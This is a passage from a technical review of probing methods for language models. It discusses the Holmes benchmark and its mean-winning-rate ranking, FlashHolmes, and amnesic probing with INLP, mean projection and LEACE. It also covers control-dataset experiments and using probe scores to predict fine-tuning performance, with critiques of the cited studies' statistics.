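| Discourse | 28 | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing, how two stretches of text are related |

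Holmes classes morphology and syntax as "formal" phenomena, because they concern grammatical rules and patterns, and the other three types as "functional". The functional types fill the main gaps in SentEval.

Holmes takes most of its material from 33 earlier works, including at least eight of the ten SentEval tasks and OntoNotes, the annotated corpus used in much of edge probing. Minimal pairs contribute the most, with 67 datasets from BLiMP and 21 from Zorro, a similar collection.

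Holmes converts minimal pairs into separate labelled examples because a probe classifies inputs one at a time. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is labelled acceptable and the same sentence with "himself" is labelled unacceptable, and a probe learns to tell such sentences apart. The test therefore loses the direct comparison that makes minimal pairs useful.

The procedure is the same for every dataset. The researchers run the text through the model and take the vectors from its last layer. For a task about one word or phrase, they average the vectors of its tokens, and for a task about a sentence, they average all the token vectors in the sentence. If the task concerns a pair, they join the two averages end to end. They then train a linear probe for up to 20 passes through the data and use the validation sentences to choose which pass to keep. If a dataset came without a standard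 split, they use 70% of its examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

The score for most tasks is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is the correlation between the predicted and correct values. The researchers train each probe five times with different random seeds and average the scores.

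### The mean winning rate

Scores from 208 datasets are hard to combine. An F1 of 0.6 may be poor on a two-class task and excellent on one with 50 classes. Waldis and colleagues therefore rank models by their mean winning rate, which they took from HELM, a large benchmark of prompted language models. On each dataset, a model's winning rate is the share of the other models that it beats. The mean over all D datasets is

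W = (1/D) Σ (models beaten on the dataset) / (M − 1)

where M is the number of models. This table applies the formula to invented scores for three models.

| | Agreement | Part of speech | Negation | Average score | Mean winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 66.7% |
| Model B | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 33.3% |

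Model A beats both others on agreement and one of them on each of the other two datasets, so its mean is (100 + 50 + 50) / 3. A ranks above B, even though B has the higher average score, because A's one-point leads on agreement and part of speech each count as much as B's ten-point lead on negation.

The measure counts a lead of 0.01 as a full win, but such a lead may be due to chance, because scores in Holmes vary between random seeds with an average standard deviation of 0.02. On datasets where most models score nearly the same, luck may decide much of the ranking.

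A model's winning rate also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model D joins, with scores of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.85. D beats A on negation but loses to B everywhere, so A and B are now tied at 66.7%. If a fifth model joins with scores just below D's, B moves ahead of A by 75% to 66.7%, although neither model's scores have changed. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) points out that the winning rate is a form of Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn points for each rival they outrank, with each dataset here acting as a voter. Borda counts are known to be sensitive to extra candidates in this way.

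The pool in Holmes is uneven enough for this to matter. Of its 59 models, 16 are Pythia models, in eight sizes and with two versions of the training text. Another model that beats all 16 on a dataset gets 16 of its 58 possible wins there.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, is more cautious about such rankings. It leaves reducing a model's results to a single number to future work because users have different priorities.

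### Reliability

Waldis and colleagues give several reasons to trust the scores. The deviation between seeds is 0.02, smaller than the 0.07 that other researchers found when they reworded prompts. Average compression is 1.9, so the labels take about half as many bits with the probe as without it. Average selectivity is 0.31, though they calculated it only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters to save computation. Scores also rise with compression and selectivity, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.65 respectively.

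The first comparison is uneven because a new seed changes only the probe's random starting point and training order, while a new prompt changes the question. In probing, the closest equivalent to a new prompt would be a different layer, probe or averaging method, which can matter much more than the seed.

Selectivity is less informative than it seems. The control in Holmes gives examples random labels, which is uninformative for whole sentences, as explained earlier. Selectivity therefore has to rise with the score on the 88 datasets from BLiMP and Zorro, and on some others.

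The average compression is also hard to interpret, because the 208 datasets vary widely in size and class balance.

### Encoders, decoders and size

FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder that Google trained to follow instructions, came first overall, but other models led on individual types of linguistic phenomena.

Scores were higher for morphology and syntax than for the functional types. Waldis and colleagues suggest that formal phenomena depend mostly on neighbouring words, whereas relations between distant stretches of text are harder to learn during training. Part of the difference may come from the number of labels in each task. The researchers observe that scores are mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 on two-class tasks and around 0.3 on tasks with many labels. All the morphology tasks have two classes, while in some discourse tasks the probe must choose among many kinds of relation.

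Among models of up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a mean winning rate of 52% and decoders 21%. These rates must come from comparisons with the full pool, since the average within the small models alone would have to be 50%. The small encoders therefore won about half of their comparisons, even though most models in the pool were larger.

The gap between encoders and decoders was widest in morphology and syntax. A closer analysis used the 20 most common tokens in the part-of-speech datasets, such as "the", whose labels should be easy to predict. Probes on BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate and more consistent than probes on GPT-2, a decoder of similar size. Pythia with 12 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 70 billion did better than GPT-2 but fell short of the encoders, even though Llama-2 is more than 600 times the size of BERT.

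This compares particular models as well as architectures. The paper reports six small decoders, but its model list has only five of that size: GPT-2 and four versions of Pythia. The encoders also had different training texts and objectives. To isolate the effect of architecture, someone would have to train an encoder and a decoder of equal size on the same text.

Within a family, the winning rate rose with model size, from about 20% to 60% across the Pythia models and from about 40% to 70% across the T5 encoder-decoders. Scores for morphology and syntax jumped once Pythia passed 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passed 1 billion, then improved slowly. Scores for the functional types started higher and rose more steadily. Because the winning rate depends only on rank, such a jump may reflect a small gain in accuracy that moved a model past many others.

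### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Waldis and colleagues compared 11 tuned models with the versions they started from. The table shows how much the mean winning rate changed. The third column is the average of the 11 published figures, which sometimes differs from the average given in the paper.

| Type | Average as reported (%) | Average of the 11 figures (%) | Range (%) |
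|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | +10 | +11.9 | −8 to +41 |
| Syntax | +5 | +4.6 | −4 to +15 |
| Semantics | −3 | −3.3 | −13 to +6 |
| Reasoning | +4 | +3.1 | −8 to +11 |
| Discourse | −1 | +0.4 | −13 to +13 |
| Overall | +2 | +2.2 | −4 to +12 |

The researchers concluded that tuned models "get better at mimicking language than understanding it", treating formal phenomena as mimicry and functional ones as understanding. The figures only weakly support this. Reasoning, a functional type, improved, recalculating the average removes the small loss in discourse, and the gain in morphology depends heavily on FLAN-UL2's 41%. Only the decline in semantics fits the conclusion well.

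The choice of tuning data seems to matter more than tuning itself. Four models started from the same 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Overall, Vicuna gained 7% and Llama-2-chat gained 4%, while Orca-2 lost 3% and Tülu-2 lost 4%. Vicuna had about 125,000 training examples and Tülu-2 about 330,000, and the researchers attribute Vicuna's success to the quality of its examples. That is plausible, but the four models also differ in other ways.

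### Agreement with other rankings

If probes really measure a model's command of language, they might rank models in much the same order as benchmarks that test a model's answers. Waldis and colleagues compared Holmes with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on school and university subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

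The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.78 for reasoning, 0.65 for morphology, and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the other types. The researchers infer that a model's reasoning ability shows up in its internal vectors. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* highlights the high figure for morphology in its summary of Holmes.

Model size could explain much of this agreement. Larger models generally do better on both Holmes and the leaderboard, so the two rankings would correlate even if the abilities they measure had nothing else in common. Correlations among models of similar size would be more informative, but the pool has few such models apart from variants of Llama-2.

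The other comparison was more direct because it tested both methods on the same sentences. The researchers evaluated 40 open decoders on 22 BLiMP datasets, covering quantifiers, irregular forms and other phenomena, once with the usual probe and once with HELM's code, which turned each minimal pair into a multiple-choice question for the model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, which means that they put about 52.5% of model pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

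Waldis and colleagues conclude that prompting can't replace probing. Their result shows that this way of prompting failed for these models, since most of the prompted scores were below chance. But it doesn't support the probes, because a ranking based on scores that are mostly noise will correlate at about zero with any other ranking, good or bad.

Scores below chance also suggest that the models lost points for reasons other than grammar. Many of the 40 models had no instruction tuning, and a model that replies with anything except one of the options may get no credit. The probe had an advantage over the prompted models because it trained on labelled examples of each kind of error.

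A fairer comparison would use the probabilities that the models assign to the two sentences, which require neither an instruction nor training. HELM itself had resorted to probabilities for BLiMP. Holmes acknowledges this and calls for a fuller comparison of probing, prompting and probabilities.

### FlashHolmes

Computing vectors for the 70 million tokens in Holmes with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six days on one graphics processor, and training the probes takes another two days. Waldis and colleagues therefore made a smaller version, FlashHolmes. It leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence and uses 1/32 of the training examples from the others.

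To choose that fraction, they used rank resolution, a measure from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, to track how far a model's rank moves when the training data shrinks. A resolution of 1 means that, with 95% probability, a model keeps its rank or trades places with a neighbour.

| Share of training examples | Rank resolution |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 0.9 |
| 1/32 (FlashHolmes) | about 1.5 |
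| 1/512 | about 2.6 |

A model's rank in FlashHolmes should be within one or two places of its rank in the full benchmark. Absolute scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because a probe with 1/32 of the examples will often score lower.

The researchers estimate that FlashHolmes needs about 3% of the original compute. That matches 1/32, so the estimate seems to assume that compute falls in proportion to the training data. But validation and test examples also need vectors, and they make up 30% of each dataset that the researchers split themselves. If FlashHolmes kept all of these examples, computing the vectors would still take about a third of the original time.

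Brain researchers have since used FlashHolmes. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) studied how small a model can be and still predict brain activity as well as a large one. They used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and had about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested compressed copies, most of them made by quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits.

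Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as those with 14 billion, and models with 1 or 1.5 billion did worse. Most kinds of compression made little difference, but one quantization method, GPTQ, usually made the predictions less accurate. Oota and colleagues used FlashHolmes to test what linguistic information the models had lost. They report that compression damages information about discourse, syntax and morphology, mostly without a matching loss in brain prediction.

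Their published FlashHolmes scores don't provide firm evidence for this. Among the 14 tasks shown, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the 3-billion one on only seven, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beats the 3-billion one on only five, although the captions describe the largest models as the strongest overall.

The scores for GPTQ look wrong. On the three discourse tasks, the GPTQ copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models have the same scores (0.433, 0.410 and 0.410), which is unlikely for two different models. For Qwen, the GPTQ scores on seven of the eight tasks listed under morphology, semantics and syntax are also identical to those of a smaller model compressed by another method. Some figures may be in the wrong column. The apparent damage to discourse from GPTQ, the largest effect in the two tables, therefore needs checking against the original results.

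### More datasets and more phenomena

Holmes has about three datasets per phenomenon on average, but they are unevenly spread. Argument structure (which subjects and objects a verb can take) has 20. Semantic proto-roles also have 20, each covering one property of a participant in an event, such as whether it exists as a physical thing. Rhetorical structure, the way parts of a text support one another, has 14. These three phenomena, out of 66, account for about a quarter of the datasets. If every dataset counts equally towards the winning rate, doing well on proto-roles helps a model 20 times as much as doing well on coreference, which has one dataset.

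BLiMP and Zorro account for 42% of the datasets in Holmes, including all those for morphology. Holmes therefore tests morphology only through three kinds of agreement and irregular forms. It has no tasks on how prefixes and suffixes build new words, for example.

BLiMP's sentences also come from templates, so those in a dataset closely resemble one another. A probe trained on some of them may learn what that template's errors look like, so its score on the rest doesn't show whether it would recognise the same error in ordinary text. SentEval keeps the words that decide a label separate between its training and test sets, but dividing a templated dataset 70/10/20 provides no similar safeguard.

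There is some evidence that the wider coverage adds information. The average correlation between the five types is 0.55, and the correlations between discourse and the others average only 0.44. If all the datasets measured one general ability, the five types would rank the models almost identically. A model's results on syntax therefore aren't enough to predict how it will do on discourse.

Random error could explain part of this, because it lowers correlations even between tests of the same ability. To check, one could split the discourse datasets into two halves and correlate the rankings from each. If the two halves correlated much more strongly with each other than with the syntax datasets, the discourse datasets would be measuring something that the syntax datasets don't.

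Waldis and colleagues accept that no benchmark is complete, and they plan to add datasets and models. The results for single phenomena are probably the most valuable part of Holmes for users. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents negation can use the negation datasets and ignore the overall ranking.

### What last-layer vectors leave out

Holmes tests only the last layer, which is rarely where linguistic information is easiest to extract. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 56 studies that reported which layers gave the best results for syntax, and found that the studies most often reported the middle layers.

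Decoders may lose more information about the current word in their last layer than encoders do. BERT learned to predict hidden words, so its last-layer vector at a position has to help identify the word there, while a decoder's has to help predict the next word. A decoder's vector at "the" may therefore mostly carry information about which nouns could follow. If so, the model no longer needs the part of speech of "the" at that point, which could explain why even Llama-2 did poorly on such an easy word.

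Waldis and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the fact that a decoder can't use the words to the right of the one it is representing. This must account for some of the gap. In "the light suitcase" and "the light faded", a decoder's vectors for "light" are identical at every layer, although the word is an adjective in the first phrase and a noun in the second. An encoder's vectors for "light" can differ because they also depend on the word that follows.

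The same limitation affects whole sentences, because Holmes averages the vectors of their tokens. A decoder can encode the error in "Katherine can't help himself" only at the end of the sentence, so a low score for the average doesn't show that the model failed to encode it.

Testing every layer would help separate the two explanations. If the gap between encoders and decoders shrank when each model used its best layer, the choice of layer would explain part of it. Holmes acknowledges that the last layer gives only a partial view and says it was chosen because of the scale of the study. Holmes also provides its datasets in one format, with code that others can adapt to particular layers.

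### Disputed categories

Conclusions about "syntax" or "semantics" in Holmes depend on how the researchers sorted the tasks. Waldis and colleagues say they kept the original studies' classifications where there were any, and their example is Tense, which they put under semantics because SentEval did. They weren't consistent about this. SentEval classed sentence length and word content as surface properties, but Holmes has no such group and puts length under syntax and word content under semantics, so recognising that a sentence contains "Alice" counts towards a model's semantics score.

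Graichen and colleagues point out that Holmes also classifies two topics from their review of syntax differently. It puts negation under reasoning, and it puts the rules for words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context, under semantics. Their review also treats agreement as part of syntax, whereas agreement makes up most of the morphology category in Holmes.

How tasks are sorted into categories can change a finding. Oota and colleagues report that morphology has little to do with how well a model predicts brain activity. But the two tasks they list under morphology measure the depth and length of phrases in a parse tree, which Holmes counts as syntax. They list agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to under syntax, while Holmes lists it under morphology. Their conclusion about morphology is therefore partly about sentence structure, and comparing the two papers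 requires looking at the individual tasks.

### English and open weights

Holmes does not reduce the bias towards English. Waldis and colleagues say that they started with English because it has the most annotated data and the widest choice of models, and that they plan to add other languages. Translating the suite would raise the same problems that earlier researchers had with SentEval, especially for the English minimal pairs that make up much of Holmes's morphology and syntax tasks.

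Holmes also needs access to a model's vectors, so it can't test models that companies offer only through a chat window or a programming interface. Researchers can test those models only through prompting or, where the company discloses them, probabilities. All 59 models tested with Holmes have publicly available weights. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) is concerned with knowledge that users can reach by talking to a model, so it leaves Holmes out of its survey of benchmarks.

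A model with open weights may still have undisclosed training data. Holmes uses well-known datasets, so some of the models it tests may have seen the texts, or even the tasks, during training. Waldis and colleagues argue that instruction tuning teaches a model to produce suitable responses and doesn't explicitly adjust its internal vectors, so Holmes stays valid even with some contamination. Their own results weaken this defence, because tuning raised FLAN-UL2's winning rate on morphology by 41%, which couldn't have happened if its vectors had stayed the same. They suggest testing whether tuning on a task leaves detectable information about that task in the vectors.

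## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can identify tense from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use tense, for example when it predicts a word. Training often doesn't penalize a network for keeping information it doesn't use, and the scores of untrained encoders showed that some information is present before training starts.

Testing whether a model relies on a property requires an experiment on the model. Researchers have trained models on data in which a property is useless, and they have removed a property from a trained model to see whether its predictions get worse.

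### Training where tense cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested encoders on SentEval's Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum tasks. They trained the encoders to judge entailment on MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help the encoders tell entailment from contradiction. They made similar control datasets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

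For comparison, they trained the same encoders on MultiNLI samples of equal size in which the property varied. One encoder adds up word vectors, and the others are BiLSTMs that keep the final state, or the average or maximum of the states. All started from pretrained GloVe word vectors. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Tense, varied | Tense, constant | SubjNum, varied | SubjNum, constant | ObjNum, varied | ObjNum, constant |
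|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, final state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points. We therefore can't tell from a probe score of about 80% whether an encoder might have needed tense or had no use for it.

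Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors, which already encoded tense and number from training on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead and trained on MultiNLI, the score on Tense fell from 78.3% to 62.9% for the BiLSTM with the maximum, and from 83.7% to 60.1% for the sum. The scores on the number tasks fell less.

The pretrained word vectors don't fully explain the probes' accuracy. When the BiLSTM with max pooling started from random word vectors and was trained on data with constant tense, it still scored 61.5% on Tense, compared with 61.1% when tense varied. For subject number, the scores were 70.6% and 70.3%. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that encoders can learn a property incidentally.

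That last step is less certain than the main result, because the control datasets keep only the main verbs' tense constant. Other verbs can vary in tense, and they are good clues in SentEval's Tense task. The program that selected the pairs also agreed with SentEval's own tense labels on only 89.4% of sentences, so the control datasets probably include some present-tense sentences by mistake.

A second experiment with artificial strings avoids both problems. Each string consists of the letters a and b, and one string "entails" another if both start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random, so that it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. When they shrank the encoder from 600 units to 10, accuracy on entailment did not drop, but the c became harder to detect. Large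 encoders may keep irrelevant details because they have room for them.

Ravichander and colleagues still see a use for probes when someone plans to reuse the vectors for another task, because what matters then is the information in the vectors, not how it got there. Finding out what a particular trained model relies on requires intervening in the model.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. Their method starts like ordinary probing. They collect a vector h for each token and train a linear probe with weights w to predict, say, whether the word is a noun. They then subtract the part of each vector that the probe uses:

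h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every word, so this probe gives all words the same score. Geometrically, the step removes each vector's component along w.

Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the flattened vectors and remove its direction too. They repeat this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new probe scores at most one point higher than always guessing the most common class would. A property with 45 classes has a direction for each class, so each round can remove 45 directions. Finally, the researchers feed the altered vectors into BERT's word-prediction layer.

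Any large change to the vectors might harm the predictions, whatever information it removes. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this harms the predictions as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

The next table shows results for the last layer. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed.

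| Property | Guessing (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
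| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily finds phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, but removing this information there doesn't hurt the predictions at all, so the final prediction doesn't need it. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. In experiments with hidden words, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm around layers 5 to 7.

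Part of speech matters much more, especially for grammatical words. With the words hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech classes cut accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" where the text had "and", and "final" where it had "a".

Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage. Their Spearman figure, printed as 8.5, must be a percentage, or about 0.09 on the usual scale, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare these probes, because 93.5% on named entities is only 7 points better than guessing, while 76% on dependency labels is 65 points better. Ranking the properties by their margin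 over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage.

That figure isn't reliable either, because ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing to predict from. For this reason, the researchers warn against ranking the properties by importance. The result for phrase boundaries supports their argument better than the correlation does.

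### What else the removal takes away

A random control shows whether the chosen directions matter more than others, but not whether they contain only the property in question. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can pick up a feature correlated with the property even when it could reach 100% accuracy without that feature.

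Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers. The first is positive if the sentence is in the past tense and negative if it is in the present, and the second is positive if the sentence comes from a story. The model uses only the second number. Past-tense sentences have the vectors (1, 1) or (3, −1), and present-tense ones have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1).

The sign of the first number gives the tense perfectly. But the probe in amnesic probing is a support vector machine, and its training favours a boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. A boundary based on the first number alone is at a distance of 1 from those points. One based on the sum of the two numbers is at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the trained probe uses both.

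Removing this direction turns a vector (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). The vector (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and the model can no longer detect that the sentence comes from a story. Its accuracy falls even though it never used tense. A second round of INLP would remove the rest.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained a version of RoBERTa to classify whether two sentences contradict each other, using data in which the presence of words like "no" and "never" didn't vary, so that it couldn't learn to rely on them. Removing information about these words should not have harmed the classifier. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. The accuracy of classifiers for two Twitter tasks fell below 60%.

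The researchers conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the removed property. That follows if one considers only the fall in accuracy. Comparing that fall with the effect of removing random directions wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, because random directions mostly miss the correlated feature.

Elazar and colleagues addressed this objection by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retraining its prediction layer. If the removal had also destroyed other useful information, the labels alone shouldn't restore the model's performance. Word accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for dependency labels. The finding about part of speech is therefore better supported, though retraining can also make up for some unrelated damage.

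### More precise ways to remove a property

Later methods remove a property without first training a probe. Mean projection, for example, takes the average vector of each class and removes the directions in which the averages differ. In the example above, if the two kinds of past-tense sentence are equally common, their average is (2, 0), and the present-tense average is (−2, 0). The averages differ only in the first number, so the method removes tense and leaves the story feature unchanged.

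*LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory behind this by proving that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector. With a convex loss, its average loss on the class is therefore at least its loss on that one vector. If all classes share the same average vector, the classifier can do no better than always giving the score it gives that vector. The method of the same name makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, in mean squared distance.

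Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent, which again started at 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label | Random | 45 parts of speech | Random | 12 parts of speech | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
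| INLP | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. INLP needed more directions than in the original study, up to 779 in a 768-dimensional space, so some must have overlapped. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions and passed the random control every time. The results come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

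In the rerun, removing dependency labels lowers BERT's score by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Most of the original drop must have come from unintended damage to other information.

The random control is also easier to pass with the newer methods. In the experiments with hidden words, removing 41 random directions barely changed the vectors. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction. Removing dependency labels lowered it to 0.81 with mean projection and 0.89 with LEACE. A fairer control would match both the number of directions removed and the amount the vectors change.

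Neither method solves the problem of real correlations between properties. If three-quarters of the past-tense sentences in the example came from stories, the average past-tense vector would be (1.5, 0.5), and mean projection would remove some of the story feature along with tense. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a method that removes a property while preserving the vectors' covariance with the label of the main task. This suits a classifier with a few labels better than it suits word prediction, because a word largely determines its own part of speech, so no method can erase part of speech and preserve everything about the word.

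*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that these guarantees also cover only linear classifiers, whereas most of BERT's layers are nonlinear. As a result, when Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, a probe on a later layer could recover most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points. Nonlinear removal would be more thorough, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may also do more collateral damage.

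*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a score for this trade-off. The score is the harmonic mean of how completely an intervention changes the target property and how little it disturbs others, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero even though it disturbs nothing. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of score to interventions on decoders, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

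Another option is to measure a behaviour that should depend on the property, instead of accuracy on all words. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does this with sentences like "The skater that the officers love is happy". It hides the verb, changes what BERT's vector at that position encodes about the relative clause, and measures how the probabilities of "is" and "are" change. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) also studies how BERT uses number through subject-verb agreement. A correlated feature could still make the result of such a test misleading, but a change in agreement is much easier to interpret than a general loss of accuracy.

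### Predicting performance from probe scores

A probe score can be useful even if the model ignores the property. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* uses the scores as a quick way to predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning, which means training the whole model further on a particular task. Probing took 0.7 hours on a graphics processor and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning on six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

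The researchers started with five language models, including RoBERTa. They damaged four of them by training on scrambled Wikipedia text for five different lengths of time, which gave 25 models in total. They probed each model's 12 layers with seven SentEval tasks, producing 84 scores per model. They used linear regression on these scores to predict accuracy on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection for testing language understanding.

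To judge the predictions, they replaced the probe scores with random numbers and calculated how much smaller the error was with the real scores:

reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probe scores) / error with random numbers

For each GLUE task, they tried every set of three scores and reported the best one.

| Fine-tuning task | Reduction with the best three scores (%) |
|---|---|
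| Entailment (RTE) | 41.7 |
| Acceptability of sentences (CoLA) | 75.7 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 47.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 72.6 |
| Matching answers to questions (QNLI) | 80.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 76.8 |

These figures are probably too favourable. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and with only 25 models, some sets will fit well by luck. The random baseline, as the paper describes it, involved no search for the best-fitting set. This difference may explain much of the results for RTE and MRPC. Reductions above 70% are less likely to be due to chance.

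The researchers also tried using the scores from all 12 layers of a single probing task, which avoids the search. The average reduction in error was 38% to 43%, depending on the probing task. But regression with 12 random numbers is a very weak baseline when each prediction is based on only 20 models. In theory, its squared error is about (20 − 2)/(20 − 12 − 2) = 3 times that of always predicting the average accuracy. Predicting the average, which ignores the probes, would therefore give a reduction of about 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The 12-layer scores did no better than that on average, but they did do better on some GLUE tasks.

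The 25 models are not independent either, since 20 of them are damaged copies of four others. If damage lowers both probing and fine-tuning scores, the two would correlate even if probing scores couldn't help a developer choose between two undamaged models. The researchers tried to rule out a related problem by checking whether three probe scores could identify a model's family. The best accuracy was 8%, compared with 24% from always guessing RoBERTa. A result so far below guessing suggests a fault in the test, perhaps that it held out nearly a whole family at a time.

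The study makes a plausible case that probing can help screen models, but confirming the size of the benefit would require a test on new models. The study also doesn't show whether the models use the information that probes find. One of the three scores chosen to predict accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task, was SubjNum at layer 1, but that score could help predict accuracy even if the models don't use subject number to classify sentiment.

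Sahak and colleagues used probe scores to track what fine-tuning changes. Training on CoLA, where a model learns to recognise unacceptable sentences, raised scores on BShift by 6.4 points for BERT and 9.2 for RoBERTa, which makes sense because BShift tests much the same skill. Training on film reviews lowered the sentence-length scores by 4.1 and 7.1 points. But only 13 of the 33 significant effects appeared in both models, so a profile of these changes describes a particular model better than it describes the training data.

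### Belinkov's review

Belinkov, who also helped create the control datasets, thinks probing has made vectors less opaque, as intended. In his review, he says that with good controls it also supports relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one model than from another. He is more sceptical about absolute claims, because a single accuracy means little without lower and upper bounds for comparison.

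Some of the weaknesses he lists are practical. Researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for, and they usually choose one that already has annotated data, often in English. They may then miss properties that the model relies on more.

He describes conflicting evidence on whether models use what probes find. In a 2018 experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states. The model got better at sentences designed to test agreement, while its general performance hardly changed. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, whereas Elazar and colleagues found that probes don't always do so. They can both be right, because the experiments tested different properties in different models. Another study in the review found that the easier a feature was to extract, as measured by description length,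 the more a model's predictions followed it.

Belinkov therefore recommends measuring a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy to learn how easily a property can be extracted, and intervening to learn whether the model uses it. He found few cases in which probing had led to a better model. In one, researchers drew on evidence that lower layers handle mostly local information to build a faster question-answering system, whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

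Probing declined soon after the review appeared in print in 2022. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of syntax in BERT-like models that year and 11 in 2023, though researchers were also moving from such models to decoders at the time. Interventions have not replaced probing, since only 19% of the studies in their survey used them.

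## Whether probe scores agree with grammatical behaviour

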